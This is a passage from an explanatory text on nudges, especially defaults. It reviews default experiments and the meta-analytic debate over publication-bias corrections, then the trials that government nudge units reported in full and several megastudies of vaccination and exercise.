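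The researchers' explanation is that people consider one side of a choice at a time, and the reasons they think of early make later ones harder to recall. People who consider the installed bulb first should therefore think of more reasons to keep it. Participants had typed out their thoughts before choosing, and they tended to list more reasons for the installed bulb, and to list them sooner. Those who agreed that they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes, or had taken the easier option, were no more likely than others to keep the default.

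The researchers repeated the study with 126 people and timed the decision to measure effort better. The faster half kept the default 57% of the time and the slower half 62%, a difference that chance could easily have produced. But in the scenario, the contractor would do all the work, so participants had little effort to avoid.

Someone who already liked fluorescent bulbs would also think of their advantages first, so the lists alone could not show that the order of thoughts affected the choice. In an experiment with another 126 people, the researchers set the order. When participants had to list reasons for the installed bulb first, the default made a difference of 39 points. When they started with reasons for the other bulb, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the order matters, although each of the four groups had only about 30 people,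 and some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which bulb to choose.

Time to think may also weaken defaults. In four experiments and four pilots reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults had a clear advantage when people had little time to decide and a trivial one or none when they had longer. The timings in the light-bulb experiment do not necessarily contradict this, because those participants set their own pace, and people who take longer may be less sure what they want.

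### A default that lowered attendance

One study tested a default for colonoscopy appointments by sending some patients a letter with a date and time already booked and leaving others to book for themselves. Of those who booked for themselves, 63% attended. Szaszi and colleagues report that attendance was 22% lower among patients with a prescheduled appointment, which means attendance of about 49% if the drop is relative and 41% if it is in percentage points.

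The default covered only the booking. An employee who ignores a letter about automatic enrolment ends up saving, because the payroll department deducts the money. But a patient booked for a colonoscopy still has to prepare for an unpleasant procedure and turn up at a time somebody else picked, so she misses it if she ignores the letter. Booking her own appointment takes effort, but it lets her find a convenient time and may make her feel committed to it.

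Prescheduling can still work for an easier task, such as getting a flu shot. *The default pull* (2012) cites a study in which employees were more likely to get vaccinated when they received an appointment time than when they had to arrange one.

### Whether a default changes what people want

When effort or delay keeps someone at a default, her preference need not change. All 1,000 employees in the invented firm wanted the same thing under both systems. A default that people read as advice may change their beliefs about the options, such as whether a plan is a good investment, without changing what they want from their savings. A default that works by setting the starting point comes closer to changing a preference, because the person may like the default option more while she is choosing. In the light-bulb experiment, however, listing the reasons in a different order removed most of that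 effect, so it probably did not reflect a settled change in taste.

Unlike most trials, the Afghan experiment included a later, neutral choice. After six months, Roshan ended the matching payments and required every employee to say whether they would keep contributing, on the same terms for all. Of those who had started with a default of zero, 40% said yes, compared with 50% of those who had started at 5%.

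The comparison is clearest among employees who never had a match. In the first two months, the default produced a gap of 47 points (1% against 48%). When everyone had to answer, the gap was 16 points (34% against 50%). Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from people not acting, but some of it remained after the default ended.

Saving had also changed some attitudes. Employees who had started at 5% scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of how important they thought saving was. They were more likely than the others to say the account had changed their desire to save (63% to 54%), but also more likely to say they could afford to save (71% to 64%). Blumenstock and colleagues point out that employees may simply have learned how much they could comfortably put aside. Some may have wanted to save all along and discovered that they could.

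## The published average and the correction for missing results

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combines the effects of nine kinds of nudge, including defaults, into a single average. The data come from more than 200 papers with over two million participants, on subjects including food, saving and energy use. The 447 effects in the corrected version average d = 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.48. If 20% of employees would normally join a savings plan, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 35%.

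Other researchers have since reanalysed the same data to correct for unpublished results. Their average effects range from about zero to 0.17. Some critics doubt that any such average means much.

(The first version of the data had 455 effects and an average of 0.45. According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, the correction changed 50 effect sizes and removed a few that came from a retracted study. Most of the changes were minor.)

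### What went into the average

Mertens and colleagues sort nudges into three categories. Information nudges make facts easier to see or understand, as when a utility tells households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. Structure nudges, which include defaults, rearrange the options or the steps for choosing among them. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend.

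Structure nudges had the largest average effect in every domain. Defaults had an average effect of 0.62 in the first version of the data, close to the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues had found. Effects were about the same size in the field and the laboratory, and in the United States and elsewhere, but more recent papers reported smaller effects. Effects also varied widely. The first version of the data implied that 95% of true effects would lie between −0.48 and 1.39, and that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

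Small studies reported larger effects than big ones. In the corrected data, the expected effect rises by 0.21 for every 0.1 increase in a study's standard error. A study of 1,600 people, split evenly between two groups, has a standard error of about 0.05, and a study of 100 people has one of about 0.2, so the smaller study would typically report an effect about 0.3 larger.

Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so could researchers choosing sample sizes to suit the effects they expect. A researcher who expects a strong effect, say from a default, doesn't need many participants to detect it.

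Mertens and colleagues tested how much publication bias could change their average of 0.43 by assuming different rates at which weaker results get published. The average would fall to 0.31 under moderate bias and to 0.08 under severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case and kept 0.43 as their main result.

### How a selection model works

An analyst can try to estimate publication rates with a selection model instead of assuming them. She assumes a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an unknown average and spread. Each study's estimate differs from its true effect by chance error, and she knows roughly how large that error tends to be from the study's standard error. She also assumes a rule for publication, such as that every significant positive result appears but only some unknown fraction of the others do. A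 computer then searches for the average, spread and fraction that would make the published results most likely.

Suppose a literature contains 40 significant positive results, which average 0.5, and 10 other results, which average 0.1. The published average is 0.42. If the best-fitting curve implies that researchers must have obtained about 60 of the weaker results, then only one in six of those reached print. Counting each of the ten published ones six times gives

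(40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.26.

The most direct evidence of selection is a sudden drop in the number of results just short of significance. Nothing about nudges should make results that narrowly miss the threshold much rarer than results that narrowly pass it. The estimate of 60 missing results is harder to defend, because nobody has seen those results and the analyst infers their number partly from the shape she assumed for the distribution.

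### Averaging over many models

Different selection models can give different answers, and some corrections do not use a selection model. One alternative is to plot each study's effect against its standard error, fit a line, and read off the value where the standard error is zero, which is the effect an infinitely large study should find. A variant uses the squared standard error instead.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) uses robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many models instead of relying on one method. The models differ in whether they fix the average effect at zero or estimate it, and in whether they assume every nudge has the same true effect or let effects vary. Some correct for publication bias with a selection rule, some with a fitted line, and some not at all.

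Each model starts with a weight, and the models that best predicted the data gain weight while the others lose it. Suppose one model fixes the average effect at zero, another estimates it at 0.20, and both start with a weight of 50%. If the data are three times as probable under the zero model, the weights become 75% and 25%, and the combined estimate is 0.05. This ratio of three is called a Bayes factor. As a rule of thumb, a factor near 1 is little evidence either way, one between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence.

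Maier and colleagues' combined estimate for all nudges was 0.04, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.00 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise enrolment in the savings plan from 20% to about 21%. Some studies contribute several related effects, so the researchers also ran the analysis with only the most precise effect from each study and got 0.11, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.24.

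| | Uncorrected average | Corrected, all effects | Corrected, most precise effect per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Environment | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
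| Other | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For all nudges together, the Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data hardly favoured either an average effect or none, though the paper's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges do not work. If the models with and without an average effect started with equal weight, about 49% of the weight ends up on an average effect of exactly zero. The remaining models must then put the effect at about 0.08 on average. When the analysis used one effect per study, the evidence favoured an average effect above zero by about three to one.

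The categories differed more clearly. The evidence against any average effect was strong for information nudges (a Bayes factor of about 34), moderate for assistance nudges (about 9), and inconclusive for structure nudges. Maier and colleagues also found signs that true effects vary in every category and every domain except finance, so some nudges could work well even where the average is zero.

### Other corrections to the same data

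*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports three more corrections. A selection model by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy gave an average of −0.01. Averaging only the studies with enough participants to detect a typical effect gave 0.07. Trim and fill, which looks for places where small studies with poor results seem to be missing and adds mirror images of the small studies with unusually good results, gave 0.08.

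Each method's estimate had a standard error of only 0.02 or 0.03. The estimates differ by more than that, so the standard errors understate how uncertain the corrected average is.

The spread of effects is harder to dismiss than the average. If publication bias is severe, 95% of true effects would lie within 1.00 of 0.08. However, Szaszi and colleagues point out that publication bias may explain much of that spread. They expect large and consistent effects from only a few kinds of nudge, including defaults.

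Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the effects in each domain. In four of the six domains, the results stop abruptly at or just below zero, but there is a long tail of large positive effects. They think the most likely cause of the abrupt stop is that unfavourable results were not published. The long tail also pulls the average above the typical result. About 63% of all effects are smaller than 0.43, and in health 73% are below the domain's average.

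In their published reply to these three critiques, Mertens and colleagues accepted that publication bias is a problem in the nudge literature, according to *How effective is nudging? #3*.

### Whether one average makes sense

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), the researchers who write the blog Data Colada, object in *Meaningless Means #1* to the average itself, corrected or not. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects among the reminders and among the food nudges.

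The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a study in a university cafeteria. Over ten days, the researchers served a pasta dish in either its standard portion or one 50% larger, at the same price, and customers ate more when given the larger portion. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudge, because customers could not choose the portion size.

The figure of 3.08 is also a misleading measure of how much more people ate, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack explains in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 post on the blog Replication Index. Everyone who finished the pasta got the same score for the amount eaten, so scores varied very little, and dividing by that small variation made d large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

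The effect at the other extreme, −0.24, came from an online study in which 750 people imagined ordering dinner. Fewer of them chose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected this, so the effect could just as well have been coded as positive. Averaging it with the pasta study gives 1.42, which would not help predict the effect of another menu or portion size.

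The largest reminder effect shows how a meta-analysis can add a bias that the original study did not have. In a study of 46 teenagers, some received twice-daily texts about going to bed on time and the others received none. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they slept. Among the 20 white participants, however, the texts had a significant effect (d = 1.18). The meta-analysis includes only that result. The article had not reported a separate figure for the other participants, and Mertens and colleagues asked for one but got no reply.

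Extreme cases like these account for only a little of the high average. When Mertens and colleagues removed the outliers from the first version of their data, the average fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. But less extreme studies may have similar problems that are harder to spot.

Joe and colleagues find the corrected averages no more believable than the published one. An average effect of zero in finance, with no variation around it, would mean that every financial nudge in the data does nothing, from setting a default type of car insurance to reminding borrowers that they had signed an honour code. They add that some missing results may show large effects, because researchers have little reason to test a nudge whose effect is already obvious.

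### Borrowing strength from other studies

Maier and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog. They agree that the nudges in the data are very different, and say they pooled them because Mertens and colleagues had. With hindsight, they would have put the word "overall" in their title. But they argue that even an average across such different nudges helps people judge a single study.

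Their example is a choice between a restaurant with 5 stars from two ratings and one with 4.7 stars from 200. Most people would pick the second, because a perfect score from two diners is probably partly luck. A random-effects model similarly moves each study's result towards the average, moving imprecise results furthest.

After correction, assistance nudges have an average effect of 0.005 and a spread (tau) of 0.117. The sleep result has a standard error of about 0.5, so the weight it gets is

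0.117² / (0.117² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.05.

The best estimate therefore moves only about 5% of the way from 0.005 to 1.18, to roughly 0.07. A study with a standard error of 0.05 would have moved it about 85% of the way.

Reading the study leads to much the same conclusion here, since the texts had no detectable effect on the full group. The calculation is most useful to someone who can't check every study, but it depends on the comparison group, and a sleep reminder may have little in common with the other assistance nudges in the data.

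Joe and colleagues reply that variation among results is a different problem from a meaningless average. If one structure is two storeys high and another is two metres high, their average height is "2" with no variation, but the number is useless because the units differ. Cohen's d is supposed to solve this by putting every outcome on one scale. The pasta study suggests that it does so only in part, because the same larger portions gave a d of 3.08 on one measure of eating and about 0.80 on another.

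### The negative effects nobody has seen

In the *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues also estimate that only 21.5% of the nudges in the data have a true effect above 0.3. Their correction lowers the estimated spread only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.32.

These numbers come from a normal curve, which is symmetric. A curve centred on 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.32 puts about 45% of true effects below zero, and about one in seven below −0.3. Yet 91% of the effects in the data are positive. The model explains the difference by treating most negative results as unpublished.

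Schimmack argues that the near-zero average depends on this assumption of symmetry. Perhaps most nudges have a small positive effect, a few have a large one, and hardly any backfire. The published results would then cluster just above zero with a long tail to the right, as they do. But they could look much the same if the full distribution were symmetric and negative results were heavily suppressed, and we cannot tell from the published data alone which account is true.

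Even under his alternative, some results are probably missing. If a nudge has a true effect of 0.05 and a researcher tests it on 100 people, the estimate will be negative about 40% of the time by chance. If many nudges have effects that small, well over 9% of the estimates should be negative unless most of the studies were large. But the missing results could be chance findings from tests of weak nudges, so they needn't mean that nearly half of all nudges do harm.

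Schimmack also calculates the average of the positive half of each fitted curve. It is 0.26 for Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 for a selection model like the one that gave −0.01. He concludes, correctly, that the corrections did not shrink the positive effects to nothing. But any curve centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half rises as the effects vary more. A government choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether its effect will fall in the positive half.

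He then uses z-curve, which estimates from the strength of the published evidence how many results would replicate. The method does not assume that true effects follow a normal curve, and he applies it only to the positive results. Of these, 66% were significant, compared with the 46% expected if nobody had selected for significance. The interval around the 46% runs from 17% to 73%, so there may have been a lot of selection or none. He estimates that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat, and that about 6% are false positives, although the true figure could be as high as 25%.

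The corrected average for all positive results is 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. These results make it hard to believe that the successes in this literature are mostly flukes. They do not give the average effect of an untried nudge, because the calculation leaves out the failures.

### When researchers adjust their results

Journals' preference for significant results gives researchers a reason to search for them. Such searching is called p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge significance. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes a fast kind from a slow kind. In fast p-hacking, a researcher discards a disappointing experiment and runs it again. In slow p-hacking, she makes small changes to the analysis, such as dropping a few outliers, until the result just passes the threshold for significance.

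Fast p-hacking always makes the published average more misleading, but slow p-hacking can make it less so. In the small invented savings trials, only rises of about eight points or more were significant, so the published average was about ten. Suppose a team that found seven points trims its data and reports eight. That result is still far above the true two points, but it lowers the published average because it is below ten and the team would otherwise have published nothing.

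The economists applied their model to the nudge data, leaving out the only six of the 213 papers that were unpublished. They took the most significant effect from each of the remaining 328 studies, reasoning that a paper needs at least one significant result to get published. The results bunched just above the threshold for significance, which suggests a good deal of slow p-hacking.

They estimate that negative and non-significant results are published 8.3% as often as significant positive ones. Their corrected estimate of the average effect is 0.171, with a standard error of 0.130. An effect of that size would raise enrolment in the savings plan from 20% to about 25%. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.43, so it includes zero and just reaches the original average.

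The effects in the analysis averaged 0.531 as published. Under the model, the published average would have been 0.959 without p-hacking, so p-hacking may have removed about 54% of the bias.

The one-twelfth figure seems to conflict with Schimmack's finding of weak evidence that studies were selected for significance. This is partly because Cai and colleagues assume one publication rate for all negative and non-significant results, while Schimmack looks for selection only among positive results. Both findings could be roughly right if researchers mainly hold back results that point the wrong way. Cai and colleagues also assume that true effects follow a normal curve, so Schimmack's objection applies to their average too.

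### Evidence from other collections

Corrections also shrink the average in wider syntheses. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew 838 average effects from 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials on health, finance and sustainability. The mean effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 (credible interval 0.044 to 0.080) after correction for publication bias.

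Unlike the corrected averages for nudges, this average is clearly above zero. But it covers financial incentives and boosts, which train people to make better decisions, as well as nudges, so it does not show that nudges alone have a positive average effect. The effects had a standard deviation of about 0.13 around the mean, which would put 95% of them between roughly −0.19 and 0.32.

Another approach is to look at preregistered studies, in which researchers have less freedom to adjust their results because they record their hypothesis, and usually their analysis plan, before they collect the data. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies that found an average effect of 0.23, about half the 0.43 that Mertens and colleagues found.

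The figure of 0.23 is a useful check because it does not depend on a model of missing results. But preregistration does not oblige researchers to publish failures, so the true average could be lower. Researchers who preregister may also test different nudges from those who do not, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

Correcting for missing results causes an especially large drop in the estimated effect of social-norm messages, such as those telling patients how many others have attended a health check. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 randomised studies of health behaviour with 85,759 participants. The average effect was 0.14 before correction and 0.01 after it, with a credible interval of 0.00 to 0.09. The effect did not differ reliably by type of message, health behaviour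 or audience.

Two details complicate that result. The uncorrected average rose to 0.19 when only studies with a low risk of bias were included, although better studies might be expected to find smaller effects. One of the largest effects, a d of 0.99, came from a 15-month statewide campaign. Most of the other studies tested a single message or letter, so the near-zero average may not apply to sustained campaigns.

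Papakonstantinou and colleagues used the same correction method as Maier and colleagues, so the two near-zero results are not fully independent. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on that method in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, which reanalyses 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. The average improvement was 0.093 before correction. After correction it was zero, and the evidence favoured no average effect by more than 60 to one.

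That analysis gave almost all its weight to models that fit a line through effects and standard errors. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average improvement was 0.064 and the Bayes factor was 0.78, which leaves open whether there is an average effect. The strong evidence against one therefore depends on attributing the larger effects in small studies to publication bias. Small studies might also have found larger effects because they tested more intensive programmes.

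*Emotion Beyond Bias*, an article on self-regulation, describes a similar split in a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudging. The average effect was 0.27 without correction and 0.29 after averaging over models of publication bias, but correcting for the larger effects in small studies reduced it to 0.004. According to the synthesis, such corrections can lower the estimate too much.

### Where the methods agree

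Every correction to the Mertens data lowers the average, to 0.31 under the mildest assumption. Schimmack's higher figures are consistent with this because they describe only the nudges that worked in the intended direction. A planner who expects an effect of 0.43 from a new nudge will therefore very likely see a smaller one.

The effects also differ widely in every analysis, and no analysis shows that all nudges fail. Structure nudges have the highest corrected average of the three categories, at 0.12 or 0.23, but the intervals run from zero to more than 0.4. Maier and colleagues did not correct defaults separately from other structure nudges.

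The case for defaults does not depend on those averages. In the Afghan savings experiment, a randomly assigned default raised participation by 40 percentage points among 949 employees. Chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large, even if journals had picked the trial from hundreds of others. Selective publication is a much more plausible explanation for an effect size of d = 1.18 in a study of 20 teenagers than for this one.

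Analysts cannot determine from the published studies how many negative results are missing, because their estimates depend on the curve they assume. A better test uses complete records of trials, including failures, such as those of government nudge units.

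## Trials reported in full by government nudge units and megastudies

When research teams report every trial they run, readers don't have to guess how many failed trials went unpublished. In the small invented savings trials, the true effect was two points, but selective publication raised the published average to about ten. If a hundred of those teams all report, their results will still vary widely, with some near ten and some below zero. But most of the chance errors will cancel out, and the average will almost certainly be between about one and three points.

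### The record of two American nudge units

Two nudge units in the United States kept full records of their trials. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with city governments. Between 2015 and July 2019 they ran 165 trials, and 87% of the results had never appeared in a paper.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all the trials run by two large US nudge units. They kept the 126 randomised trials that had a clear control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no cash incentives, which together tested 241 nudges on more than 23 million people. In one trial, members of the armed forces got either the usual email about rejoining their savings plan or a shorter, personalised one that stressed what they stood to lose. In another, a city sent postcards urging people to repair their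 homes to meet the building code.

On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points from 17.3%, a relative increase of 8.0%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 2.0 points, so the average effect is clearly above zero.

DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, but the units had tried only two such nudges, both in one trial. The 1.4 points therefore measure the effect of letters, emails, reminders and similar messages, and provide almost no evidence about defaults.

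The median effect was 0.5 percentage points, which is lower than the average, and a quarter of the effects were 0.06 points or lower. DellaVigna and Linos found that two overlapping groups fitted the results much better than a single normal curve, which fitted badly. One group contained 78% of the trials and had effects centred on 0.35 points, and the other had effects centred on about five points. The successes in the second group included reminders to pay a sewer bill.

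This is close to the lopsided pattern that Schimmack suspected behind the published studies, and unlike the symmetric curve that Maier and colleagues fitted to them. No more than a quarter of the nudge units' estimates were negative, and chance alone would have produced some of those. That is a good reason to doubt that nearly half of nudges do harm, although government letters are not a fair sample of all nudges.

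### Why journals report larger effects

For comparison, DellaVigna and Linos applied the same criteria to published trials from two earlier reviews. The 26 papers that qualified tested 74 nudges on 505,337 people. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points, about six times the nudge units' figure. From a base of 26.0%, that was a relative increase of 33.4%.

The two averages can be converted to Cohen's d with the formula used for the savings trial. For the nudge units,

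d = ln[(0.187/0.813) / (0.173/0.827)] × 0.551 ≈ 0.05,

and the same calculation for the journals gives 0.23.

The result depends, though, on whether effects are converted before or after averaging. The *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022) gives average log odds ratios with each nudge converted first. These correspond to a d of about 0.15 for the nudge units and 0.28 for the journals, so the journals' figure is less than twice as large. The nudge units' figure rises so much because small gains on a very low base produce a large d. The median nudge in the units' record has a d of only about 0.06.

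The published trials were also much smaller. Their median nudged group had 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials, so a typical published trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, compared with 0.8 points for the nudge units.

Some small trials without a significant result appear to have gone unpublished. The strongest result cleared the threshold for significance by less than one standard error in nine of the 26 papers, and fell short by less than that in only two. The nudge units' results showed no such jump at the threshold.

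DellaVigna and Linos then fitted a selection model that let true effects follow two overlapping curves instead of a single normal one. They estimate that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. Correcting for this lowers the average effect in journals from 8.7 to 3.9 points. They conclude that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those found by nudge units.

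That share is fairly uncertain. One version of the model puts it at 66% (with a standard error of 26 percentage points) and another at 77% (with a standard error of 19). Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the kinds of nudge tested. For example, researchers delivered 28% of the published nudges in person, and those had an average effect of nearly 15 percentage points, while the nudge units almost always wrote to people.

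DellaVigna and Linos also used the model to simulate what readers would see under different conditions:

| Nudges tested | Size of trials | Selective publication | Average effect seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals' | Journals' | Yes | 7.3 points |
| Journals' | Nudge units' | Yes | 6.3 points |
| Journals' | Journals' | No | 3.8 points |
| Nudge units' | Journals' | Yes | 3.4 points |
| Nudge units' | Nudge units' | Yes | 2.4 points |
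| Nudge units' | Journals' | No | 1.4 points |
| Nudge units' | Nudge units' | No | 1.4 points |

Small trials do not bias the average effect when everyone reports them, as the last two rows show. Selective reporting inflates the average somewhat even when trials are large, because nudges with very small true effects still fail to reach significance and go unreported.

Researchers had turned only 16 of the nudge units' 126 trials into papers, and trials without significant results again seemed to be under-represented. Yet the average effect in those 16 was 0.97 percentage points, slightly lower than in the full record. With so few papers this could be luck, but selective publication also inflates the average less when estimates are precise and effects vary little.

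### Errors in the journals' average

Some of the largest published effects did not come from valid tests of a nudge. In another Data Colada post, *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) sorted the 74 effects by size and read the papers, starting with those that reported the largest effects.

The three largest effects came from a Swedish supermarket, where an actor dressed as an employee spoke to customers on their way to the bananas. The researchers compared these shoppers with the previous week's sales instead of a randomly assigned control group. By that comparison, two of the messages appeared to raise the share of organic bananas from 25% to 76%, and one of those only told shoppers that organic bananas cost no more. The fourth-largest effect came from a study by a former Cornell professor whom the university had found guilty of misconduct, including falsifying data.

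The seventh was a mistake in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis compared school cafeterias that had both nudges and a professional chef with cafeterias that had neither, and recorded a 27-percentage-point difference in the share of pupils who took fruit. The schools had already differed by nearly 22 points before the experiment began, and the chef may account for some of the remaining five.

Uri and colleagues repeat their objection that such averages combine interventions that do not belong together. The average for environmental nudges, for example, includes both the banana messages and a letter telling households that a researcher would come to check whether they had put a "no junk mail" sticker on their mailbox.

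In their *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"*, DellaVigna and Linos call the criticisms largely fair and acknowledge the errors about the bananas and the chef. They had included the Cornell professor's paper because no journal had retracted it and they did not want to pick among studies. They then rechecked the largest half of the effects and found one more study they would rather have left out. The average effect in the journal studies falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points without the three cases the bloggers identified.

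That is still more than four times the nudge units' average. But those few results accounted for nearly a third of the original gap, and DellaVigna and Linos did not recalculate the 70% attributed to selective publication. The comparison between journals and nudge units is therefore less precise than the headline figures make it appear.

The 1.4-point average is more meaningful because, as DellaVigna and Linos point out, nearly all of the nudge units' trials changed a message from a government to its citizens and measured an outcome the agency wanted to improve. The average still covers both flu shots and parking fines, but it is a sensible first guess for an official about to rewrite a letter.

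### Megastudies

A megastudy avoids much of this mixing by testing many interventions on the same population, over the same period and with the same outcome measure. It also makes failures easy to publish, because they appear in the same paper as the successes. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) describe one that their team ran with Walmart's pharmacies in autumn 2020. Behavioural scientists designed 22 text messages about the flu vaccine, and the team randomly assigned nearly 700,000 customers to receive one of the messages or none.

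*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman and colleagues, 2022) found that all 22 messages it tested increased vaccination, by an average of 2.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.8%. The most successful message told patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Sending more than one message worked better than sending one.

A later megastudy used that phrase in every message. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) report on 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients due for a COVID-19 booster in November 2022. Some got no message, and the rest got one of eight sets of texts. The basic set said that a booster was recommended and waiting. Others added infection rates in the patient's county, links to facts about boosters, or a free ride to and from the pharmacy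 through a taxi app.

After 30 days, the texts raised booster uptake by an average of 1.05 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%. The eight sets differed little, and the free ride did not raise uptake further. The basic set added 1.0 point and the worst added 0.95. The best, which proposed an appointment at the day, time and branch of the patient's last vaccination, added 1.2. Most groups had nearly half a million people, enough for the researchers to tell that these differences were not all due to chance, but the best set produced only two more vaccinations per thousand patients than the basic one.

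Most of the effect therefore came from sending a reminder, and clever additions did little. But the basic text already contained wording that had worked well before, so the trial can't show what a plain reminder would have achieved. In the nudge units' trials, effects were about as large when the control group also got a message (1.3 points) as when it got none (1.4), which suggests that rewriting a poor letter can matter as much as sending a new one.

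The average effects in these large trials are all small:

| | People | Nudges | Share acting without a nudge | Average increase | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge units | 23.6 million | 241 | 17.3% | 1.4 points | 0.05 |
| Walmart flu vaccine | 689,693 | 22 | about 29% | 2.0 points | 0.05 |
| CVS booster | 3.66 million | 8 | about 5% | 1.05 points | 0.11 |
| Journals | 505,337 | 74 | 26.0% | 8.7 points | 0.23 |

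Exercise programmes produced more varied results. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week digital programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Weekly visits rose significantly in 45% of the programmes, by 9% to 27%, and the rest had no clear benefit. The most successful programme gave tiny rewards to people who came back after missing a planned workout, so it had features of both a nudge and an incentive.

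The best result out of 54 is also likely to be an overestimate. If every programme truly raised visits by 10%, and each estimate had a standard error of five percentage points, chance alone would typically push the highest of the 54 estimates to about 21%. Duckworth and Milkman call this the winner's curse and advise adjusting the top result downwards before recommending that programme.

### How well experts forecast the results

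Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and nudge-unit staff to predict them. The median academic expected an average effect of 4.0 points in the nudge units' trials, nearly three times the actual figure, and 7.0 points in the trials published in journals. The median practitioner came much closer for the nudge units, predicting 1.95 points.

Experience seems to have made forecasts more accurate. In the 2020 working paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, the median forecast for the nudge units was 5.0 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment and 3.5 among those who had run at least five. Practitioners predicted 3.3 points for the trials in journals, far below the published average of 8.7 but close to the average after correction for selective publication.

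These expectations may help keep the published effects large, because a researcher who expects a seven-point effect has little reason to recruit the thousands of people needed to detect a one-point effect.

Nobody in the megastudies was good at predicting which nudge would work best. Impartial judges failed to identify the most effective gym programmes. Neither experts nor lay people expected "waiting for you" to be the best flu message. In the CVS trial, both groups expected free rides to beat the other reminders. The White House had backed a similar ride scheme in 2021 without evaluating it.

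### What a complete record leaves out

The nudge units reported every trial they ran, but they did not choose their trials at random. Their leaders told DellaVigna and Linos that the choice depended mainly on whether the agency had usable data, enough people to write to, and the money to run a trial. Agencies that ask for help may also differ from those that do not. Their letters might be unusually bad and so easy to improve, or they might have unusually good managers who had already fixed the letters.

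DellaVigna and Linos found no link between the size of the effect in an agency's first trial and the number of trials that followed. If agencies had run more trials after a successful first one, the record would have been biased towards easy cases. The Behavioural Insights Team also often agreed the number of trials with a city in advance.

The units also had to compromise on what they tested. Their staff typically rated the final design three out of five for how close it came to the one they had wanted, while most academic authors rated theirs four or five. Partly for this reason, DellaVigna and Linos regard 1.4 points as a probable lower bound on what behavioural science can do. They add that an agency can adopt the best version from each trial and improve on it later.

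Megastudies also select which ideas get tested. For the Walmart trial, the organisers invited about 100 scientists to propose studies, received more than 30 designs and accepted nine, partly based on their own forecasts of which would work. The results cover every message sent but leave out the rejected designs. Duckworth and Milkman add that a strict format, such as a fixed number of texts, rules out some inventive proposals, and that most megastudies so far have tested messages and small rewards over a month or two. Royer (2021), in *Benefits of a megastudy approach*, cautions that a megastudy's findings might not apply to other people and places.

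Trials reported in full can also measure too narrow an outcome. The CVS researchers counted only boosters given at CVS, so their results don't distinguish patients who would otherwise have gone to a rival pharmacy from those who would have gone without a booster. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 trials from the nudge literature with over 20 million participants. They identify such substitution and people's initial motivation as two reasons why measured effects differ between evaluations.

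## Why the same nudge works in one place and fails in another

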